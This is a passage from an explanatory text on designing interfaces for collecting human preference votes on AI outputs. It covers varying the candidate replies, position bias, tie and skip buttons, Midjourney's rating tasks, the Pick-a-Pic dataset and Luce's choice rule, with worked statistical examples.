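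Asking for originality may do less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the replies they could classify to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. For the tenant, "write one blunt draft and one polite draft" is a safer way to get two different drafts than "write two creative drafts".

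Zhang and colleagues tested what such candidates would teach a model by building three sets of training data from the opening messages in PRISM. One set used replies sampled from a single Llama model, another used PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third used replies that Llama had written to differ from one another. GPT-4o then chose the reply in each pair that better fitted a given value, such as respect for tradition. The researchers trained models on those choices and checked whether the models' answers had moved towards that value.

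With the first two sets, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. With the deliberately varied replies, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. They improved even on secular values and self-expression, which they already favoured. Training needs pairs in which one reply expresses the value and the other doesn't, and ordinary sampling seldom produces them.

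These results show what a model could learn from people who chose consistently according to one value, but not what it would learn from real votes. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, and real people would care about many other things in the replies. GPT-4o's choices agreed with the researchers' labels 86% of the time on secular versus traditional values and 78% on the other pair of values.

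Meta used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, annotators chose from three deliberately varied Llama replies and one ordinary Llama reply. Including the ordinary reply lets researchers measure how often people choose it over the varied ones. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether a split vote reflects real disagreement.

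Instructing a model to vary its candidates can change more than the intended trait. A model told to write a blunt letter might also leave out the tenancy agreement, so the user's vote would reflect both tone and content. The developer also can't use the result as a win rate for the model, since users would not ordinarily get either reply. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways to build variety into the model, including training that favours good but rare replies. If that works, two samples drawn without special instructions become more useful.

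### Finding one person's favourite

After a user picks between two drafts, the assistant still has some uncertainty about what they prefer, so it could ask again with a different pair. UserAlign, a method designed by Pădurean and colleagues, does this. It starts with a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images. Half are ordinary samples. For the other half, the model lists interests that people might have and generates one candidate for each.

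UserAlign describes each candidate by a list of numbers and assumes that a person's taste gives each number a weight. The weighted total is the candidate's score for that person. Each round pairs the method's current best guess with the candidate that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights that still fit the person's earlier picks. After the pick, the method rules out every set of weights under which the losing candidate would have scored higher. It stops when no other candidate could beat the best guess by more than a chosen margin.

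Ruling out weights this firmly means assuming that people never contradict themselves, so one careless click can rule out the person's real taste. But when the researchers dropped this assumption, the method usually reached their limit of 199 questions without finishing. Pădurean and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for a short session about a single task.

With users simulated by GPT-4o mini and no margin for error, UserAlign needed about 19 questions to settle on a dinner suggestion, 21 for a travel suggestion and 49 for an image. This is not impressive, because someone who never contradicts themselves can find the best of 20 candidates in 19 comparisons, and the best of 40 in 39, by comparing each winner with the next candidate. UserAlign's advantage comes from stopping early. With a larger margin for error, it needed about 11 questions for dinner and 16 for travel, and its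 choice beat GPT-4o's default answer every time.

The researchers also tested it on 960 people recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site. The table shows how often participants who followed their own taste, rather than playing a character, preferred each method's final choice to the model's default answer.

| | Dinner, 5 questions | Dinner, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
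|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Pairs chosen at random | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| No questions, random candidate | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

Most of the benefit comes from asking users to compare candidates at all. Five questions with random pairs raised the win rate for dinner suggestions by about 30 points. Choosing the pairs cleverly added nine points after ten questions about dinner. For images, it added about three points after 20 questions, which is within the margin of error.

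Pădurean and colleagues argue that comparing pairs is easier than picking from a large set because people only have to make one small decision at a time. With a pool of 1,000 dinner suggestions, more than anyone would want to read, UserAlign's choice beat the default 91% of the time after 10 questions and 97% after 20. But the users were simulated, and the researchers did not compare UserAlign with people choosing from a full list.

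A list of 20 one-sentence dinner ideas might well be faster to use than repeated comparisons. Image tools let people scan a grid of four or more pictures. Twenty full letters to a landlord would be much harder to scan, but ten rounds of comparing letters is also a lot to ask of someone with no heating. Sessions in the human study took about seven and a half minutes, and the participants were paid.

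### Options left off the screen

All of these methods can only find what is among the candidates. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. The person picks the apple, and the developer records a preference for apples. With a million more votes, the developer would have a more precise estimate but still wouldn't know that anyone wanted a mamey. Survey researchers have known for decades that the choice of options can strongly affect a poll's results.

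Deliberately varying the candidates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even with Meta's instruction, 40% of the sets contained no reply that leaned towards traditional values. In UserAlign's dinner pool, a vegetable risotto and a chickpea curry appear only among the second ten suggestions. If the pool had stopped at the first ten, the method would have chosen a chicken dish for a vegetarian with high confidence.

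The choice of candidates also affects which response users pick. A developer who prefers polite letters can show two polite drafts to every tenant who asks for a letter. The tenants will all send polite letters, and the votes will seem to show that they prefer them. A tuned model that usually writes politely will produce the same pairs even if the developer doesn't intend it. Training on those votes won't make blunt drafts any more likely to appear.

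Early picks can narrow what people see later. PRISM's participants never found out whether another model would have handled their third message better. In UserAlign, each answer affects which candidates come next, so a candidate's share of wins depends partly on which candidates the method paired it with. A developer who wants to reuse such votes should store how the pair was selected and any instructions given to the model, as well as the request and the two candidates. Otherwise, someone who later finds that blunt drafts lost most of their comparisons won't know whether the drafts were compared with ordinary replies or with replies the model wrote specifically to beat them.

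## Laying out the comparison and its buttons

The layout of a comparison can change the votes even when the two responses stay the same. Someone may pick the left-hand one because it is on the left, or pick either just to dismiss the question. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the choice of interface "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how subtle changes affect users.

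Few figures are available from chat companies, so the best detailed example is a coding tool. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. When a programmer pauses, the extension shows two continuations of the code from different language models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

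### When to interrupt

Copilot Arena hardly interrupts anyone, because programmers who use such tools expect suggestions and can easily ignore them. But few suggestions lead to a vote: the extension served over 4.5 million, and the number of votes was about 0.26% of that. Each vote compares two completions, so if each suggestion was a single completion and all of them appeared in pairs, there were 2.25 million pairs and about 0.52% of them led to a vote. The true rate is uncertain, because some suggestions appeared alone and others may never have reached the screen.

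The votes come from the rare cases when a programmer accepted a completion. A programmer who kept typing may have rejected both completions or never looked at them.

People vote far more often on a site they visit to compare models. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the French government opened in October 2024. By February 2026, the site had collected over 250,000 votes on about 600,000 prompts, or roughly four votes for every ten prompts. But schools and universities use the site widely, and many of the people voting there may not need the answers.

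Like Copilot Arena, a chat assistant has users with real needs, but it usually interrupts them to ask which reply they prefer. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Young complains that comparisons break his concentration during research and long brainstorming sessions. When pressed for time, he skips the question or picks a reply at random. One comparison appeared while he was discussing end-of-life planning and his father's Alzheimer's. In *I like the way you had it before*, another ChatGPT user calls the boxes a hindrance and misses a version in which one click dismissed them. If ChatGPT stored that click, it counted a dismissal as a preference. These posts show what can go wrong, but people who post complaints are not a fair sample of users.

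Bad timing should show up as many comparisons without a vote, and as votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read both replies. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had visitors compare chat models trained by AI agents, and counted a vote only if there had been time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. The study also mixed in pairs with one off-topic answer, and voters got 100 of these 102 checks right. Such filtering can remove careless votes, but it can't recover the opinions of people who left without voting.

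Avoiding comparisons in conversations about illness or death is considerate, but the developer then needs another way to test how its models handle those conversations.

What triggers a comparison matters too. One user in the forum thread *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"* had previously seen the two-reply screen only after giving a thumbs-down. If one of the candidates is the reply the user has just rejected, the other has a large advantage. The developer should count those votes separately from votes in comparisons that appear unprompted.

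### Columns or stacked text

Columns let the user see the start of both replies at once, but they need a wide screen. On Young's iPad, the columns cut off a few characters at both edges of each reply, so he had to scroll sideways through both. Stacked replies can use the full width, but a long first reply pushes the second off the bottom of the screen, and the user can choose the first without seeing the second.

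To find layout faults, the developer can break down the votes by device. Suppose the order is random and the first reply wins 51% of the time on laptops but 65% on phones. With random order, the first reply should be no better on average than the second on either device, so the phone layout is probably causing the gap. Similarly, if long replies do worse on tablets than elsewhere, the tablet layout might be cutting off text.

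The two candidates should also look alike. Visual Studio Code normally shows a suggestion as grey text starting at the cursor, so the top completion would have been part grey and the bottom one all grey. In pilot studies, this mismatch was more likely to confuse people, so Chi and colleagues repeated the first line in grey at the top.

Users may need to try a reply before judging it. The person who started the thread about the two-reply screen couldn't copy the code to test it without voting, because the whole box around each reply acted as a button. Another user didn't have this problem in the same browser, though a later poster couldn't select text either. Where the fault occurs, the vote records which code the user wanted to try first. A separate button under each reply would avoid this. Copilot Arena has a similar weakness by design, since accepting a completion casts the vote before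 the programmer has run the code.

A more ambitious layout breaks the replies into separate claims. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes DxHF, a tool for annotators in which a language model extracts the factual claims from each reply. The tool makes the more relevant claims stand out and links related ones across the two replies, and annotators can still open the full text. This should help with a long factual comparison if the model extracts the claims correctly. It would help less with the tenant's two letters, where much of the difference is in tone.

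### Left, right, top and bottom

Position bias is a tendency to pick a reply because of where it appears on the screen. Suppose that 20% of voters always pick the left-hand reply, and 60% of the others prefer reply B to reply A. If B is on the left, it gets all of the first group's votes and 60% of the rest, or 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If B is on the right, it gets only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If B came from a developer's new model, and the developer always put that model on the right, it would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse, and collecting more votes would make it more confident in that conclusion.

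With random order, B is on each side half the time and wins 58%. The direction is now right, but B's lead over an even split has shrunk from ten points to eight. In general, if a share $t$ of voters always take the same side and a share $p$ of the others prefer B, random order gives B a win rate of

$$w = (1-t)\,p + \frac{t}{2}$$

Random order also lets the developer measure the bias. In the example, the left-hand reply wins 68% of the time when it is B and 52% when it is A, so it wins 60% overall. Without bias it would win 50%. The extra ten points are half of $t$, the share of people who always choose the left, so $t$ is 20%. The developer can then calculate the underlying 60% preference for B. To do this, the developer needs to record which side each reply was on and assume that the people who always choose the left would have split like everyone else if they had read both replies.

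The bias in Copilot Arena was much larger. Chi and colleagues randomised the order, and users still chose the top completion 86% of the time. The researchers wondered whether people were accepting it by reflex because Tab is the easier keystroke. The median time to accept was 6 seconds for the top completion, 9 seconds for the bottom one and 7 seconds overall. They concluded that the choice was not automatic and took these times as a sign that users considered both completions.

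Six seconds is also long enough to read the top completion, like it and accept it without looking at the other. Another of their findings fits this explanation. When the two completions were more alike, people who accepted the bottom one took longer, presumably because they were looking for the difference, but people who accepted the top one did not.

If the bias came entirely from people who always take the top completion, those people cast 72% of the votes, and only 28% of votes reflect a comparison. The published strength scores are close together, from 0.07 for the best model to −0.15 for the worst. By the formula given earlier for reward models, the best would beat the worst about 55% of the time. If only 28% of votes reflect a comparison, about 70% of the people who compared the two would have preferred the best model. If instead every user leans towards the top by the same amount and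 a better completion can outweigh this, the figure is about 61%. Either way, random order protected the ranking, but the scores make the models look more alike than they are.

Such a strong bias is not inevitable. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and see the answers in columns. In a sample that *DIAL* (2026) uses, people chose answer A 2,771 times and answer B 2,659 times, so A won 51% of the votes that named a winner. The two sites differ in too many ways to attribute the more even split to the columns alone. An even split can also occur when equal numbers of people always choose the left answer and always choose the right.

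Language models that stand in for human voters have position biases of their own. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, while all three models it tested favoured that reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time.

### Waiting for both replies

Chat assistants usually stream replies, displaying the text as the model writes it. If both candidates stream, the user can read the faster one and vote for it before the other has finished. This can bias votes toward the faster model whichever side it appears on, so randomizing the order does not remove the bias.

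Copilot Arena avoids the problem by showing neither completion until both are ready. Users then have to wait for the slower model, and Chi and colleagues found that the longer the wait, the less likely people were to accept either completion. Holding completions back therefore makes each vote fairer but reduces the number of votes. Slow pairs lose more votes than fast ones, so the missing votes are not a random sample.

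The researchers shortened the wait by changing which models they paired. For example, if two models take one second and two take two seconds, only one of the six possible pairs is ready after one second, so showing each pair equally often gives an average wait of 1.83 seconds. If the developer instead pairs the two fast models half the time and the two slow ones the other half, the average falls to 1.5 seconds. Each model appears as often as before, but users never compare a fast model with a slow one.

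Copilot Arena's method is a compromise between these two. It estimates from past data how long each pair will take, gives each pair of models $i$ and $j$ a score $\theta_{ij}$ that tends to be higher for quick pairs, and draws pairs with probability

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\theta_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k<l} e^{\theta_{kl}/\tau}}$$

The draw heavily favours quick pairs when $\tau$ is small and becomes almost even when it is large. Chi and colleagues set $\tau$ between 5 and 10 so that slow pairs still appeared. The median wait fell from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, and every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

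Two full chat replies can be slow to load. ChatGPT's label in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* included the warning "Responses may take a moment to load." Holding replies back so that they appear together also hides a difference in speed that users will notice after release. If the new model takes twice as long to answer, the win rate won't reflect that, so the developer has to test speed separately.

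Sometimes one of the two replies never arrives, as ChatGPT users have complained, and a vote on the other alone is misleading. Copilot Arena shows a single completion when one model returns nothing or when both return the same text. This prevents meaningless votes, but it also means that a model loses no votes when it fails, so the developer needs to count failures separately.

Nearly identical pairs are harder to filter. Lambert's textbook reproduces one he received from ChatGPT, as an example of how noisy preference data can be.

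### What the label says

When asked "Which response do you prefer?", the tenant has to decide whether to judge accuracy, tone or readiness to send. Google's *feedback policies* tell AI Studio users to choose the response they prefer, and add that this shows which outputs people find "most helpful". People often do prefer the more helpful response, but they may also prefer a less helpful one because it is funnier.

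Experiments outside chat suggest that such details matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips of a delivery vehicle taking short routes in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. It might score more points in one clip but make better decisions on the way to the goal in the other. The researchers taught everyone the scoring, then randomly assigned them to different versions of the task.

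In one experiment, some participants saw each route's points on the screen, and others saw how far the route fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their choices shifted towards whichever measure they saw. Training people to apply one of the measures had a similar effect. Changing just the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only in some settings.

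Choosing between letters is much less clear-cut than scoring a game, so the size of these effects may not carry over. The results still suggest keeping distracting information off the screen until after the vote. Copilot Arena, compar:IA and RSI Arena all hide the models' names until then, and compar:IA also hides its estimate of the energy used.

ChatGPT's labels mentioned a new version, which might make users look for improvements or faults. They also promised that the user's choice would improve ChatGPT, which could sway that choice too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe they are training a system. For example, a tenant might vote for the polite draft because they want ChatGPT to be more polite, but send the blunt one. To test whether a label has this effect, the developer can show each of two wordings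 to a randomly chosen group of users and compare the win rates.

### Ties, bad pairs and skipping

A screen with only two buttons forces a choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes answers that reflect a stable preference from those that reflect a weak one or none, but a two-button screen records them all the same way.

Suppose 100 tenants compare drafts from an old and a new model. Of these, 42 prefer the new model's draft, 28 prefer the old one's, and 30 see no real difference. If those 30 have to choose and split evenly, the new model wins 57% of the votes. With a tie button, the developer can leave out the ties and report 60%, or count each tie as half a win and get 57% again. The developer also learns that 30% of the tenants saw no real difference.

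Forcing a choice still has some merit, because a tie doesn't show which reply a reward model should score higher, and a tie button may tempt people to stop reading before they notice a difference that matters to them. Lambert's eight-point scale for paid raters is a sensible compromise, because it has no midpoint but lets raters mark a preference as slight.

The case for adding tie and "both are bad" buttons is that people use them often. In the Chatbot Arena sample of 7,738 votes, voters chose a tie 11% of the time and judged both answers bad 19% of the time. With only two buttons, nearly 30% of the votes would have been recorded as preferences the voters did not express. In RSI Arena, 12% of the accepted votes were ties and 10% were "both are bad". Visitors to such sites may ask harder questions than people using an assistant for everyday tasks, so a chat company should expect different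 figures.

Researchers disagree about what a tie means. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, which suggests ties occur when models are about equally good. But in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found almost no link between ties and how close two models' ratings were. In their data, ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Ratings that ignored ties also predicted later results slightly better.

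The two samples may count draws differently. Tang and colleagues report that draws make up 30% to 40% of their votes. That is close to the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in the other Chatbot Arena sample, so they may have merged these categories. Merging them would blur the result, because two good answers to an easy question and two failures on a hard one would both count as draws. Huang and colleagues do merge them when they calculate ratings, counting each such vote as half a win for each side. That is reasonable for ranking models but hides how often both responses failed.

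A separate "both are bad" button gives the developer information that a choice between two replies cannot. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe such a vote with a threshold. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then the voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

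A vote for A or B depends on the difference between the answers, while a vote against both depends on the threshold $r$, which can move. Chen and colleagues studied about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change over that period. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties did not change, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

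The researchers found the same rise among individual voters over time, and it remained after they adjusted for the language and difficulty of the questions. They conclude that people became harder to satisfy as AI improved. A developer that sees more "both are bad" votes this year than last could therefore think its model had got worse when it hadn't. Chen and colleagues recommend including some unchanged models as a reference. When they used votes on other models' pairs to correct for the shared trend, the average monthly rise on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

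If both drafts for the tenant are bad but one is clearly less bad, a vote against both doesn't record which is better. With only a button for each draft, the vote would record the preference but not that both were bad, as with the pairs of wrong answers in *Stupid Feature*. It would be better to ask which reply is better, allowing a tie, and then whether the better one is good enough. The second question adds a click, so it should be optional.

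Users need separate buttons for skipping and for declaring a tie. A tie means the user compared the replies and found them about equal, while a skip means they didn't want to judge. Without a way to skip, people in a hurry pick at random or abandon the chat. The developer should record the number of comparisons shown and votes received, and check whether people skip more often when the replies are long or the request is urgent.

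Young also asks for a comment box so he can note when one answer has better reasoning but reads badly. Richer feedback can be more reliable, though it is much slower to collect. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 designers at Apple spent about ten minutes with each of four feedback tools. Six researchers then judged samples of the resulting pairs without knowing which design the feedback favoured.

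| Feedback tool | Designs covered | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Writing comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Marking the design with notes | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revising the design directly | 64 | 76.1% |

The forced choice was by far the fastest, but the researchers agreed with it no more often than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Wu and colleagues had already filtered out the obviously bad designs, so the forced-choice pairs were close, while the other three tools compared a design with an improved version of itself. Even so, a large number of quick picks between similar candidates may show very little agreement about quality.

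### Where the conversation continues

ChatGPT continues from the reply the user picks, which gives people a reason to choose carefully. But it means they are also choosing a starting point for their next request. The tenant may pick the polite draft because it cites the tenancy agreement, intending to ask for a blunter version next. The developer then records a vote for politeness. Wu and colleagues explicitly told designers to pick the better starting point when both designs were poor.

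People may also change their minds after trying a reply. One user in the thread about the two-reply screen found that both replies stayed in the conversation, with arrow buttons to switch between them, so they could test both and continue from the better one. The developer should store both the first click and which reply the user's next message follows, because if many users switch, the first click is a poor measure of what they want.

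A fault here can damage the conversation as well as the data. In *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"*, the user who started the thread got the beginning of their own chat log as Response 2. They clicked it "for fun" and lost the messages that followed. Another user saw a similar Response 2 and avoided it. In the stored votes, the first user's click would look like a preference for the chat log over a normal answer.

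Comparison sites such as compar:IA and RSI Arena let visitors ask follow-up questions before they vote, so they can find out whether a model can correct a mistake. But this doubles the reading, which is a lot to ask of a tenant who just wants to send a letter, and a request such as "cut the second paragraph" may improve one draft and ruin the other.

The developer also needs a rule for users who type their next message without choosing. The assistant has to continue from one of the two replies, but the developer should not store that default as a vote. If the default were always the left-hand reply, storing it as a vote would look the same as position bias.

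## Offering image, design and website variations

Image generators usually return several pictures for one request, while chat assistants usually return one reply, largely because pictures are quicker to judge. Most people can look over four pictures in a few seconds and see which they like, but a second draft of a letter takes about as long to read as the first.

A request in words also leaves most of a picture open. Midjourney's *Personalization*, an older help page for a subscription image generator, uses the prompt "a cat in a field of poppies". The prompt doesn't specify the cat's colour, how much of the frame it fills, or whether the picture should look like a photograph or a children's book illustration, so the model has to decide. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports the company's explanation that its algorithms used to fill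 such gaps with "preferences" of their own, which generally reflected the combined tastes and biases of Midjourney's users. Someone who wants the cat for a birthday card may not know which style they want until they see it, and it is then easier to point to than to describe.

The practice has carried over to video, where it uses more computing time. By default, Midjourney makes four five-second clips from each video prompt. At standard resolution, this uses 8 minutes of the subscriber's allowance of time on the company's graphics processors (GPUs), compared with 2 minutes for a single clip. Users can ask for one or two clips instead. Clips also take longer to judge than images, since watching four in turn takes 20 seconds.

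### What people do with the grid

People use Midjourney on its own website or through the chat service Discord. On Discord, the images arrive in a grid with buttons labelled U1 to U4. Pressing one separates the chosen image from the grid so the user can enlarge it, as Midjourney's *Upscalers* explains. *Creating on Web* lists the website's buttons for liking, trashing or downloading an image, making subtle or strong variations of it, and turning it into a video.

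All of these actions may reveal a preference, but some are better evidence than others. Before version 5, the U buttons enlarged the image and used GPU time. Now they only separate it from the others and use no GPU time. A U click logged before version 5 is therefore stronger evidence than one made today, because the user spent GPU time on it.

Enlarging an image takes up to twice as many GPU minutes as generating the original images. Midjourney's high-definition images already come at the largest size and can't be enlarged further, so a developer who counted enlargements would learn nothing about people who work in high definition. Midjourney also recommends one of its enlarging tools for correcting awkward hands and odd facial expressions, so someone who uses it may like everything about the picture except the hands.

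A request for variations is harder to interpret. Midjourney's *Modifying Your Creations* recommends variations for people who are happy with an image but curious about changes that might improve it. People who find an image close but not usable probably press the same button. Either way, they preferred it to the other three as a starting point. A download suggests that the user has a use for the image, though some people will download two and ask a friend to choose. Running the same prompt again could mean that none of the four was good enough, or that the user liked them all and wants more.

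These actions also don't always produce a single winner. If a user enlarges two of four images and ignores the others, the developer can infer that the user preferred each enlarged image to each ignored one, which makes four preference pairs. The developer can't tell which of the two enlarged images the user liked better.

Position bias is easy to check in a grid. Midjourney's four images come from the same prompt, so if over many grids people choose the first image more often than the fourth, they are probably reacting to its position.

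### Midjourney's rating tasks

Midjourney describes enlarging and varying images as tools for the user, and asks for feedback separately on a page of rating tasks. Midjourney's *Complete Tasks* describes one task where people scroll through grids and click the images they like best, and another where they pick images for the company's public Explore page. Before a new version comes out, users may also see two images and choose the more appealing one, or press Skip.

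A developer shouldn't pool the answers to these questions. A picture of a melting cathedral might belong on the Explore page, even if the person who chose it doesn't want their own pictures to look like that.

Choices in the first task are added to a personalisation profile, which changes the images the person gets later. If one person likes muted photographs and another likes bright cartoons, their choices don't cancel out as the two tenants' votes did.

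According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start, should be fairly stable by 200 and still improves with 2,000. Likes count for much less. *Introducing Personalization on Mobile*, from Midjourney's sister app for anime images, niji journey, tells users that liking images in the feed affects their default profile "very, VERY slightly". That seems sensible, since people may like a picture because it is funny or a friend made it. Profiles can also carry over to a newer model. Midjourney's *Using the Website* says that a default profile from version 7 works with version 8.2.

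Users originally built their profiles by ranking pairs of images. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* announced the scrolling list as faster and more accurate, and as a way to avoid "feeling anxious about 1v1 image comparisons", but gave no figures for the gain in accuracy. When a user doesn't click an image in the list, they may have disliked it or scrolled past without noticing it. With a pair, the developer can be more confident that the user saw both images.

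Midjourney still used pairs to prepare version 8. In the final round before the launch, announced in *V8 Rating Party*, it asked people to choose the more beautiful of two images in strongly different styles. Those differences make each choice more informative about taste. However, the images came from random prompts by other users, so raters couldn't say whether an image was what they had asked for. A rater might find a gloomy oil painting more beautiful than a cheerful drawing and still want the drawing for a birthday card.

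Before it introduced personalisation, Midjourney stopped giving free GPU time to people who rated images, because a large group, "perhaps as much as 50%", seemed to be abusing the scheme, often with automated tools. Midjourney later restored the rewards, added bot detection and threatened to ban people for pressing buttons at random. It now gives an hour of GPU time to each of the day's top 2,000 raters. If half of all ratings were random clicks, a real 60% preference for one image would show up as 55%, and the company would need about four times as many ratings to detect it.

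ChatGPT and Gemini also generate images, but it is unclear whether either asks users to compare them.

### Pick-a-Pic

Researchers outside these companies needed their own data on which images people prefer. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues ran a free web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and users could keep comparing images until they changed the prompt. The researchers released more than 500,000 comparisons on about 35,000 prompts. These users were judging images made from their own prompts, unlike the raters who helped prepare version 8 of Midjourney.

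Kirstain and colleagues used the choices to train PickScore, a reward model for images. It correctly predicted people's choices in 70.5% of cases, slightly better than expert annotators, who were right in 68%. Other researchers later trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, directly on the choices.

The pictures now look dated, and a newer dataset, HPDv3 (2025), is about twice as large and covers more recent models. A newer dataset from a working app is harder to find. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists two newer comparison sites for generated images, GenAI Arena and K-Sort Arena, and reports no public data from either.

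### Turning one pick into three pairs

Reward models usually train on pairs, so a developer with a grid of four images has to convert each pick into pairs. If someone chooses image A from A, B, C and D, they presumably prefer A to each of the other three, which gives three preference pairs. The click doesn't show how they would rank B, C and D against each other.

The three pairs are not independent because they all come from the same choice, so one mistaken click can make all three wrong. Pick-a-Pic's pairs also overlap, since the winning image stays on the screen for the next comparison, but the user makes a new choice each time.

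Treating the pairs as separate votes makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a developer fills each grid with one image from a new model and three from the old one, and people can't tell the difference. Over 1,000 grids, they pick the new model's image about 250 times. Each pick counts as three wins over old images, for a total of 750. In each of the other 750 grids, the new model loses once, to the old image the user picked. It therefore wins 750 of the 1,500 pairs, or 50%, as it should.

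If those were 1,500 independent votes, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. But the 750 wins came in blocks of three from only 250 clicks, so the real margin is about 3.6 points. A developer who used the smaller figure would too often mistake chance variation for an improvement. It is safer to calculate the margin by counting each grid as one observation.

### When two candidates are nearly the same

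A developer can avoid splitting the pick into pairs by using a formula for choices among any number of candidates. The usual one is Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. It gives every candidate a positive strength $v$, and the chance of picking candidate $a$ from a set $S$ is its share of the total strength:

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v_a}{\sum_{b \in S} v_b}$$

If $v = e^r$, where $r$ is a reward model's score, the rule for two candidates becomes the formula given earlier for reward models. The pairwise strength scores that developers use to rank models are based on the same idea.

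The rule assumes that adding a candidate doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. If people choose A twice as often as B when those are the only two candidates, they should still do so when C is added.

This assumption fails when two candidates are nearly the same. Suppose an image generator offers a watercolour and a photograph of the cat, and users split evenly, so the two have equal strength. The generator then adds a second photograph, almost identical to the first and with the same strength. Under Luce's rule, each image should now get a third of the picks.

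But a second photograph gives people who wanted a watercolour no reason to change their minds. They still make up half of the users, while those who wanted a photograph now divide between two, so the real split may well be 50% for the watercolour and 25% for each photograph. The odds between the watercolour and the original photograph would then have gone from even to two to one, although nobody's taste has changed.

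Converting the picks into pairs doesn't solve the problem. Out of 100 people, 50 choose the watercolour over the first photograph and 25 choose the first photograph over the watercolour, so the watercolour wins 67% of the stored pairs between them. If the same people saw only those two images, it would win 50%. In a grid with one watercolour and three similar photographs, each photograph would get about 17% of the picks, and the watercolour would appear to beat each one 75% of the time.

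This could happen often, because samples from one model tend to resemble each other. A sample in a different style gets the votes of everyone who dislikes the common style, while the rest split the votes of everyone who likes it. A reward model trained on these pairs would score watercolours much higher than photographs, even though the two are equally popular.

The developer can reduce the error by grouping similar images, then estimating how many people choose each style and which image they choose within it. This works only if the groups match what users notice. A computer may group two photographs that users see as different because the cat seems friendly in only one. The developer can also show two images at a time, which takes more screens but doesn't split votes among similar images. Deliberately making the candidates different also helps, for the reasons given earlier about letters.

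### How far people agree about designs

People may also disagree about the same pair of images or designs, even when the candidates are clearly different. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) measured this for phone screens in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make four designs for each of 100 screen descriptions, such as a login page or a media player. This gave six pairs per description, or 600 in total. Twenty people, ranging from students with an introductory course in interface design to people with design-related jobs, each judged all 600 pairs, making 12,000 judgements.

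On average, two participants chose the same design 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen at random. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.25.

Some of this disagreement could be guesswork, because participants had to rate one design as better or much better than the other and couldn't choose a tie. When they called a design much better, their choice matched the majority's 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for weaker preferences. Even so, more than a fifth of strong preferences went against the majority.

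The strength labels also meant different things to different people. One participant used "much better" for almost none of the pairs, and another used it for 94%. A developer who gave strong preferences extra weight in training would mostly be giving extra weight to people who choose strong labels often. Comparing each strong preference with how often that person expresses one would be better.

Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and was also high for search pages. Peng and colleagues suggest that people agree more about screens with a clear structure and an obvious main action. Login screens don't fit this explanation well. The researchers describe them as more constrained than a social media feed, yet agreement on them was among the lowest, at around 54% to 57%. The order of the types may be partly due to chance, since the 100 descriptions were spread across 20 types of screen, an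 average of about five each.

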